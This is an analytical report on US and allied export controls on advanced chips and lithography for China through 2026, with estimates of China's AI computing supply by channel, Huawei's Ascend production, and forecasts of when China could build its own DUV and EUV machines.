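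So the rules sorted immersion machines by quality and by customer. The main measure of quality was overlay, the error in how a machine lines up one layer on top of another. Overlay matters a great deal when a plant prints a single layer in several passes. From September 2023 the Netherlands required licences for ASML's newer immersion models, which have an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the American equipment rules. It added models with an error of up to 2.4 nm, but restricted their sale only to plants that made advanced chips. A Chinese plant making 28 nm chips could still buy these models.

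Restricted and unrestricted plants use the same machines. A machine bought for 28 nm work can print the same patterns as the stockpiled ones used to make China's 7 nm chips. A seller can check what a customer makes at the time of the order, but it is much harder to know what the customer will be making three years later, or whether a restricted plant is sending its wafers to an unrestricted one for a few processing steps.

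By a rough calculation, one immersion lithography machine could do the immersion printing for about 80,000 usable chips a month, each the size of an H20. If the machine exposes 275 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time, and needs 35 immersion passes for a 7 nm chip, it could finish about 4,500 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for about 60 chips, which makes 270,000, and about 80,000 would remain if the plant had to throw away 70% of them. The plant would also need etching, deposition and inspection machines, as well as memory for the chips. But the number of machines involved is small, so a few sales to the wrong customers would make a noticeable difference.

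Because the allies allowed these sales, the control on chips could no longer keep China from making AI chips at about the 7 nm node, and it became important to track the size and quality of that production. The control could still keep China from buying the best processors, and the lack of EUV still made newer nodes hard to reach.

### Memory, and then the whole world

In December 2024 the bureau turned to another control point, high-bandwidth memory, and restricted its sale to China, including memory that SK Hynix and Samsung made in South Korea. This could hold back Chinese AI chips no matter how well SMIC made them. The same package covered 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the government's list of restricted buyers. It came more than two years after the first chip rules, so Chinese firms had time to stockpile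 memory.

The following month the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which was far more ambitious. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies, and restricted exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. As well as choosing which goods to deny China, the bureau would have decided how much computing power most countries could have.

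The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office. Companies and allied governments objected. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

The bureau did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. In the meantime, exporters had trouble telling which parts still applied, because some had restated older requirements. In May 2026 the bureau had to confirm that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, as they had since 2023.

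### The H20 and the H200

American policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, this time citing the speed of the memory and of the links between chips. Three months later it assured Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

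In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau gave two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit an existing chip.

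The officials who wrote the rule had also learned from the H20, a chip designed for China. A chip qualified only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports of each model to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so China could receive at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. A chip designed only for China would have had no American sales, so its export limit would have been zero.

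Exporters also had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity needed for American customers, and that the Chinese buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment before it left. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

The easier review applied only to exports from the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through America on their way to China, which let the US government collect a 25% tariff on them, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. His opponents wanted to deprive Chinese AI laboratories of computing power. The argument for selling is stronger the sooner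 China would have good chips of its own without these sales.

Few H200s arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was apparently not due to a lack of American effort. Three people with knowledge of the matter described him pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

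The Chinese government was also deciding which chips to let in. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received limited numbers of H200s. Each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China. The Trust never faced this problem, since the Soviet Union took every kilogram of uranium it could get. A government that turns down good chips probably expects its own industry to gain more from the protected market than its AI developers lose.

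On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling the H200 in China, although it still had US approval to sell the chip there (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

### What is in force in December 2026

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed most of the diffusion rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, and restricted supplies to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

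It also tightened a control on foundries. A foundry must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips, whatever the customer calls them, unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise. The new rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the bureau has not approved the chip's designer.

| Item | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|
| AI chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second or more | Licence required, normally refused |
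| Restricted AI chips below both limits, such as the H200 | Licence required; case-by-case review if they ship from the United States and meet the conditions, otherwise normally refused |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Licence required above a set performance |
| EUV machines | No deliveries; the Dutch government has not licensed any since 2019 |
| Immersion DUV machines | Depends on the model and on what the plant makes |
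| Help from Americans to plants making advanced chips | Licence required |

The 4,800 threshold still helps determine which chips need a licence. Officials also used to normally refuse licences for chips above it, but for chips shipped from the United States, the point of normal refusal is now more than four times as high.

In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies in which listed firms own at least half, which would have made it harder for those firms to buy through subsidiaries. It suspended the change that November, during a trade truce with China. The suspension runs until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), after which the rule applies again unless the bureau has extended the suspension.

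## Where China's AI computing power comes from under the controls

By early 2026, Chinese companies could use AI computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, although the 2022 rules had kept the H100 itself off the Chinese market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, bases this estimate on the chips that Chinese companies had obtained through four channels up to about the end of 2025.

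| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | Sales figures, mostly from company filings |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% | Chips shipped, multiplied by rated speed |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% | Simulation based on known data centres |
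| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | | |

Legal purchases and rentals made up just over half of the total, and American rules mostly allowed both at the time. Smuggling supplied about a sixth by these figures, though it gets more attention.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a chip's rated speed divided by that of an H100. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of 15,832, so each counts as 1 H100e. An A100 counts as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. This measure leaves out memory speed, software quality and whether the chip performs as advertised.

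Other methods give similar estimates. A second ChinaTalk author based his on how much computing Chinese AI models seemed to need and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though he admitted to a lot of guesswork. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million, about 9% of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, using mainly customs records, puts China's share of the computing power added since 2022 at about 10%.

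A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, close to Zakaria's figure for chips inside China. If they were counting 8-bit operations, it is about 800,000.

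### What China bought before each rule

Chinese buyers had a different chip to choose from after each change in the rules. ChinaTalk's sales figures show how much each one added.

| Period | Nvidia chips sold | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| After October 2023, until April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

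AMD's sales add a few percent at most. In the year when Nvidia could sell chips with a slower link, China bought two and a half times as much computing power as in the two previous years, when there was no limit. Fast-growing demand explains at least part of the increase, but the rule clearly did little to stop it.

The H20s look modest in the table because of the unit it uses. Measured by memory speed instead, 1.5 million H20s were equivalent to about 1.25 million H200s. They may be the most valuable chips China has bought for running AI models, as opposed to training them.

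The H200 was supposed to add much more in 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to records released by a House committee (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026), so the 879,000 chips should not be counted in China's supply.

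Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports.

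Those 600,000 chips can't all have been part of the $2.4 billion, because they would then have cost only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Whoever owns them, they have more computing power than all the foreign chips China had legally bought by April 2025. By November 2026 the Chinese government, rather than American export controls, was keeping them out of the mainland.

### Smuggled chips

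In the cases prosecutors and journalists have described, a company outside China usually buys servers openly, then passes them on through front companies and brokers. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so sellers there advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers estimated the total from both the selling and buying sides of the trade.

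On the export side, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000, or 282,000 H100e. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central guess was that investigators detect a quarter of smuggled chips, so each known chip stands for four. But they thought the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

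The estimate from the Chinese side is the number of sellers multiplied by the number of chips each might sell in a year, plus an allowance for buyers who arranged their own shipments. Its median was 700,000 chips. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, although some press reports probably describe the same chips at both ends.

Two allegations account for nine tenths of the 282,000. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment is explicit only about $510 million of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025. No court had ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI compiled them. A plea deal supports one of the smaller cases, which involved 1,776 H100s.

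A single case can change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's model gave 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it. For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate of 140,000 chips from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The 90% range for that estimate was about 17,500 to 780,000 chips.

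Trade statistics give some evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, although customs records often disagree for innocent reasons and not every server contains AI chips.

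CNAS concluded that smuggling significantly undermined the controls. The 660,000 H100e of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of what China had, so whether it supports that conclusion depends on which total it is compared with. Smuggled chips are also less useful than legal ones in large data centres, because Nvidia won't repair them.

### How one investigation went

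The second large allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips went to China.

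The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By mid-November 2026 Commerce had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, although four other agencies wanted it to.

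The world's stock of AI computing power grew about elevenfold in those two years, so a penalty at the end of an investigation does little about the chips a company bought at the beginning.

The case also shows that the channels in ChinaTalk's table can easily overlap. The missing chips count as smuggled if they went to China, but as rented if a Chinese company is renting them in a Malaysian data centre. The rental arrangement might have been legal until November 2026.

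### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia chip can rent time on one in another country and use it over the internet. American rules mostly controlled where chips went, so this was generally legal as long as neither the customer nor the use was restricted.

Rental is the largest item in ChinaTalk's account and the least certain. Zakaria started with data centres that Chinese companies were known to use, including a large ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. He assigned a range to each, and another to the capacity he might have missed, then drew random values from those ranges 200,000 times. The median was about a million H100e. The market is large enough to supply that much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 estimate, puts the amount that anyone could rent commercially at about 9 million H100e.

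Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use much of this for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that seems too pessimistic. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another, so if they are all in the same building, the customer's distance hardly matters. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have trained models in data centres like those in Thailand and Malaysia. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

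The latest chip rule is aimed at this gap. The Commerce Department announced it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the change as a shift from controlling where the hardware ends up to controlling who uses it. The rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also covers data centres anywhere that could supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

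Without a licence, a data centre is limited to a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. Data centres with a digital link between them count as one, so it is hard to get round the limit by splitting a large site into small ones. To keep using a million H100e without a licence, Chinese customers would have to spread them over about 1,350 unconnected sites, which would be useless for training a large model.

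Systems that recommend products or videos are also exempt, provided that the operator reports on them and checks how customers use them. Several of China's leading AI developers run online shops or social media platforms, which use such systems heavily. The same chips can also train language models, so keeping them to the exempted use depends on the operator's checks.

The penalty for ignoring the rule is losing future access to American chips. That is a serious threat to a data centre that plans to grow, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres serving Chinese AI companies after the Trump administration decided in 2025 not to enforce the diffusion rule.

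Even so, the United States can do more about rented chips than about those China gets in other ways, because a government can tell a data centre to cut off a customer but can't recall a chip from a warehouse in Shenzhen. If the rule works, it could remove up to a third of China's supply within months, although some customers would presumably turn to smuggled chips.

### Chinese chips with foreign parts

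Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend series of AI chips, which account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's domestic total. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller designers supply the rest. Measured by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

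Rated speed probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk counts the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main 2025 chip, as about 0.77 of an H100. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that favours keeping the controls, reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found the chip performed 60% as well as an H100. At 60%, the 650,000 910Cs would equal 390,000 H100e rather than 500,000.

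Many of the chips also contained foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and each 910C contains two. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought the wafers through another company.

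Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. These would have required roughly 2 million working dies, since most of the 2024 chips were an older model with only one die each. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied nearly all of them, even if many broke. SMIC also made some dies, but Huawei's growth in those years depended on foreign stock about as much as the first Soviet reactors did.

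The high-bandwidth memory also came from a stockpile. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced restrictions on it on 2 December 2024, and companies had until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. The total stockpile reached 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Officials had once defended short notice by arguing that six months would let Chinese buyers stock up. In this case the buyers did so within a month of the announcement, though press reports had warned them well before it.

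### Wafers, working chips and memory

As the foreign dies ran out, Huawei came to depend on SMIC. The number of chips SMIC can make depends on how many wafers it can process at about the 7 nm node and how many of the dies on each wafer work.

Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A common model of this is:

share of dies that work = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

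Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres to illustrate the problem. If 70% of these chips work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. SMIC's actual defect rate isn't public, but this estimate is good enough to show why Huawei made the dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, so much smaller.

| Chip | Area of each die (mm²) | Dies on a wafer | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
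|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 665 | About 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | About 143 | 35% | 50 |

One wafer yields 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs, although both chips use two dies. The 950 is slower than the 910C, at about half the speed of an H100, but Huawei still gets more than twice as much computing power from a wafer of 950s.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year. At 25 chips per wafer, that takes about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's capacity. If the share of working dies were a quarter as high, it would take 24%. SMIC has other customers, but wafer supply is not limiting Huawei's production.

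High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. A fault in one layer of the memory can ruin the whole stack. CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month to make it at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues noticed that when Chinese officials asked for relief in trade talks, they asked for this memory rather than lithography machines or access to TSMC.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign memory, Huawei could make only about 300,000 chips in 2026, fewer than the year before. Epoch AI's estimate, updated in September 2026, is 1.5 million. The table shows where Epoch AI expects the memory for these chips to come from. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed, and its total is slightly less than Epoch AI's own total of 880,000 H100e.

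| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The prediction that Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was nearly right, as Epoch AI's figure is 240,000. But it was a poor guide to Huawei's total output, partly because the stockpile lasted longer than expected and mainly because Huawei designed a chip that didn't need high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues had considered that option and thought it unsuitable for leading AI models.

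They had a point, since the 950PR's memory is slow. It can read a 70-gigabyte model about 23 times a second, compared with 57 for the H20. Huawei therefore intends the chip for processing users' requests, which depends mostly on the processor, and saves high-bandwidth memory for the chips that generate replies. This makes better use of scarce memory, but the 950PR is still not a good all-round AI chip.

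About two fifths of Huawei's 2026 output, measured in H100e, still depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. After that, Huawei will need more memory from CXMT or smugglers, or more chips that can do without it. Epoch AI stresses that its figures for smuggled memory are speculative. It infers them from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

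### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s (H100e). Huawei's 880,000 H100e is less than 4% of that, and would be no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power.

The gap between Huawei and Nvidia may widen before it narrows. CXMT could be using 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by 2028, twenty times as many as at the end of 2025. Using only Chinese supplies, Huawei could then make about a million H100e of chips a year. But Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million H100e a year by then, so Huawei's output would still be around 1% of Nvidia's. Even with ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei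 would reach only 11%.

In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Nvidia's lead would probably be much larger by then, but China would be making several times as much computing power in a year as it had obtained in total by the end of 2025. The controls would therefore look more successful if judged by China's output relative to Nvidia's than by the amount of computing power China has.

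### How much supply the controls have cost China

No one can observe how many chips China would have without the controls, but there are some clues. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At their rated speed, those chips would equal nearly 4 million H100e, more than four times Huawei's expected output. Companies also asked to export 3.4 million chips in six months. If those were all H200s, they would have more than doubled China's total supply.

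Both figures are probably too high. To reach one, SMIC would have had to give all of its most advanced capacity to Ascend chips. The other may be inflated because companies may request more than they need when they expect officials to cut the number. But the figures still point to a large shortage, which fits the prices in China, where smuggled chips have sold for one and a half to two times the normal price.

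The controls caused much of this shortage, particularly of memory and Nvidia's newest chips, but the Chinese government also contributed to it. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong show that since 2025 it has been willing to make its own AI companies wait. Estimates that ignore this will overstate the controls' effect in 2026.

Supply that comes through several channels is also awkward to use. Training a large model takes many similar chips in one place, with fast links between them, which is hard to assemble from batches of smuggled servers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

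### Why the effect on AI models is harder to see

The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China about 10%, a sevenfold difference. The world's total grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a sevenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth. Counting the chips that China rents would reduce the gap to about 16 months. Yet EconoTimes reported that American senators who wrote to the Commerce Department in November 2026 cited estimates that China's best AI models were only six to nine months behind.

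The quality of a country's best models depends on more than its stock of chips. Companies use most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, and a developer with a modest number can concentrate them on one important model. Developers behind the leaders also avoid repeating some of the leaders' failed experiments. The shortage gives Chinese engineers a reason to write more efficient software, which would make the controls look weaker in tests of model quality even while they limited the supply of chips as intended.

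Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers that American models give, a technique called distillation. In April 2026, just after a classified briefing, the Republican chairmen of two House committees named it, along with smuggling and remote access, as one of China's ways around the controls. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), they also believed that the controls had strengthened America's lead. They may have seen good evidence for this, but the statement gives none that an outsider could check. If distillation is important, some of the apparently Chinese computing power behind a model is American computing power that someone else paid for.

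It is often unclear which chips a developer used, which matters because the chips' relative value depends on the task. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs equal 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full precision, or about three to one. For the newer Ascend 950 series, the ratio is closer to five to one. Huawei's disadvantage is greater in training models than in serving users.

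The clearest sign that the controls affected a particular model is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to using Nvidia chips. The attempt delayed DeepSeek. The controls caused that delay if DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips because it couldn't get enough of Nvidia's, but they were at most an indirect cause if it was trying to please the Chinese government.

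## Forecasting when China can make its own lithography machines

Every advanced chip China makes today depends on lithography machines built by ASML. If China could build immersion DUV machines as good as ASML's, its chipmakers could keep adding 7 nm capacity without a Dutch licence, and with Chinese EUV machines they could move on to newer nodes. Published forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to 2044, and much of that spread comes from forecasters dating different achievements.

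### Inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, each about 25 microns wide, which turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The laser hits 50,000 droplets a second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). In 100 hours, it has to hit 18 billion. Debris from the tin can also dull the mirror that gathers the light. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese source would have to be powerful, reliable and clean to count as real progress, in a story Daily Sabah carried in full as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

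The light source has to be powerful because the mirrors absorb most of the light. Even the best mirrors for this wavelength absorb about 30% of what reaches them, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, so about 17 watts would reach the wafer. Each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a weaker source means longer exposures and fewer wafers an hour.

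The mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss and have to be almost perfectly smooth, because bumps a few atoms high scatter light of such a short wavelength. In ASML's newest type of EUV machine, the optical system has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to make. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that developing it took more than 10 million working hours, or about 5,500 years of work for one person.

The circuit pattern is on a mask, which in an EUV machine is also a mirror. The machine sweeps a narrow band of light across the mask while the mask and the wafer move. The optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so the mask must move four times as fast as the wafer and stay synchronized with it. The stage that carries the wafer positions it to within a nanometre, checking and correcting its position 20,000 times a second.

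Finally the light reaches the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chipmakers buy it separately, mostly from Japan. Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV resists, and they supply less than 1% of resists even for older DUV machines, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. If China built its own EUV machine but used Japanese resist, it would still need another government's permission.

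An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. If each component had a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day, and any failure stopped the machine, it would stop about every ten days. Few people understand more than one part of the machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that those who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work.

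China can't buy the parts that are hardest to make, because ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. ASML also owns Cymer, which makes its light sources, and nearly a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors.

### From a light source to a production line

News reports tend to treat five achievements as one:

- a light source that works by itself
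- a prototype in which the source, mirrors, mask and stage work together
- a working chip printed on that prototype
- a machine that a chipmaker has tested on its own production line and decided to use
- large-scale production, with many machines making chips for sale

ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. It sent out its first sample machines in 2006 and began shipping a model for high-volume production in 2017. TSMC and Samsung put EUV into commercial use in 2019. A forecast of commercial chips within five years of the prototype would have been wrong by more than a decade.

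Some announcements concern a different kind of machine. In 2025 the city government of Hangzhou presented a lithography machine that could draw lines 8 nm wide, and Chinese media reported that China had got around ASML. CSIS explains that the machine draws point by point with a beam of electrons. It is useful for research and for making masks, but far too slow for mass-producing chips.

### Turning ASML's history into dates

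In June 2026 Low, Turner and Dean published the forecast for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They forecast dates only for the last of the five achievements, large-scale commercial use. They did this for Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and for Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips. They began with base rates, which are estimates based only on how long the same thing took before.

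The forecasts use two methods. One measures how long the world's chip industry took to develop the technology and adds that to the year China began. The other starts from the ASML machine most similar to China's latest one and adds the time ASML took to get from there to the machine being forecast. Each method gives an early and a late date for each type of machine.

| Machine | Starting point in China | Matching period elsewhere | Years | Forecast |
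|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 2002: the lithography firm SMEE starts up | 1988 (first DUV research machine) to 2018 (TSMC's 7 nm production) | 30 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV | 2011: SMEE's first DUV machine | 1991 (ASML's first DUV machine) to 2018 | 27 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV | 2025: a 28 nm prototype | 2007 to 2015 (ASML's first machine suited to 7 nm) | 8 | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV | 2025: the same prototype | 2007 to 2018 | 11 | 2036 |
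| EUV | 2015: the Made in China 2025 plan | 1997 (an American research consortium) to 2020 (TSMC's 5 nm production) | 23 | 2038 |
| EUV | 2021: Huawei takes a central role | 1997 to 2020 | 23 | 2044 |
| EUV | 2025: a prototype in Shenzhen | 2008 (ASML's later demonstration machines) to 2020 | 12 | 2037 |
| EUV | 2025: the same prototype | 2006 (ASML's earlier demonstration machines) to 2020 | 14 | 2039 |

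The forecasters used these dates to set starting estimates of the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. They argue that anyone who expects these machines in the 2020s needs a strong reason.

ASML is the only precedent for EUV, and it has almost 99% of the immersion DUV market. The ranges in the table therefore show only how much the forecast depends on which dates are matched. They don't account for China working faster or slower than ASML did. The last two rows would give about 2033 and 2034 if China needed a third less time than ASML did, and 2041 and about 2044 if it needed a third more.

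Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV but never brought a machine to market. The base rates come from ASML, which succeeded, so they leave out some chance of failure and look too early. On the other hand, ASML had a machine suited to 7 nm in 2015, and TSMC didn't start 7 nm production until 2018. ASML's customers moved from one node to the next on a commercial timetable, and ASML had little reason to build a machine long before they wanted it. A country that wants 7 nm machines now doesn't need to follow that timetable.

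The hardest thing to estimate is how much progress China has already made. American analysts had the same difficulty with the Soviet Union in 1947, when they didn't know that the first Soviet reactor was already running. According to 凤凰网's *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家* (2026), the head of Zeiss's semiconductor business thinks China needs roughly another 15 years for EUV, but conceded that outsiders can hardly tell how far Chinese teams have got.

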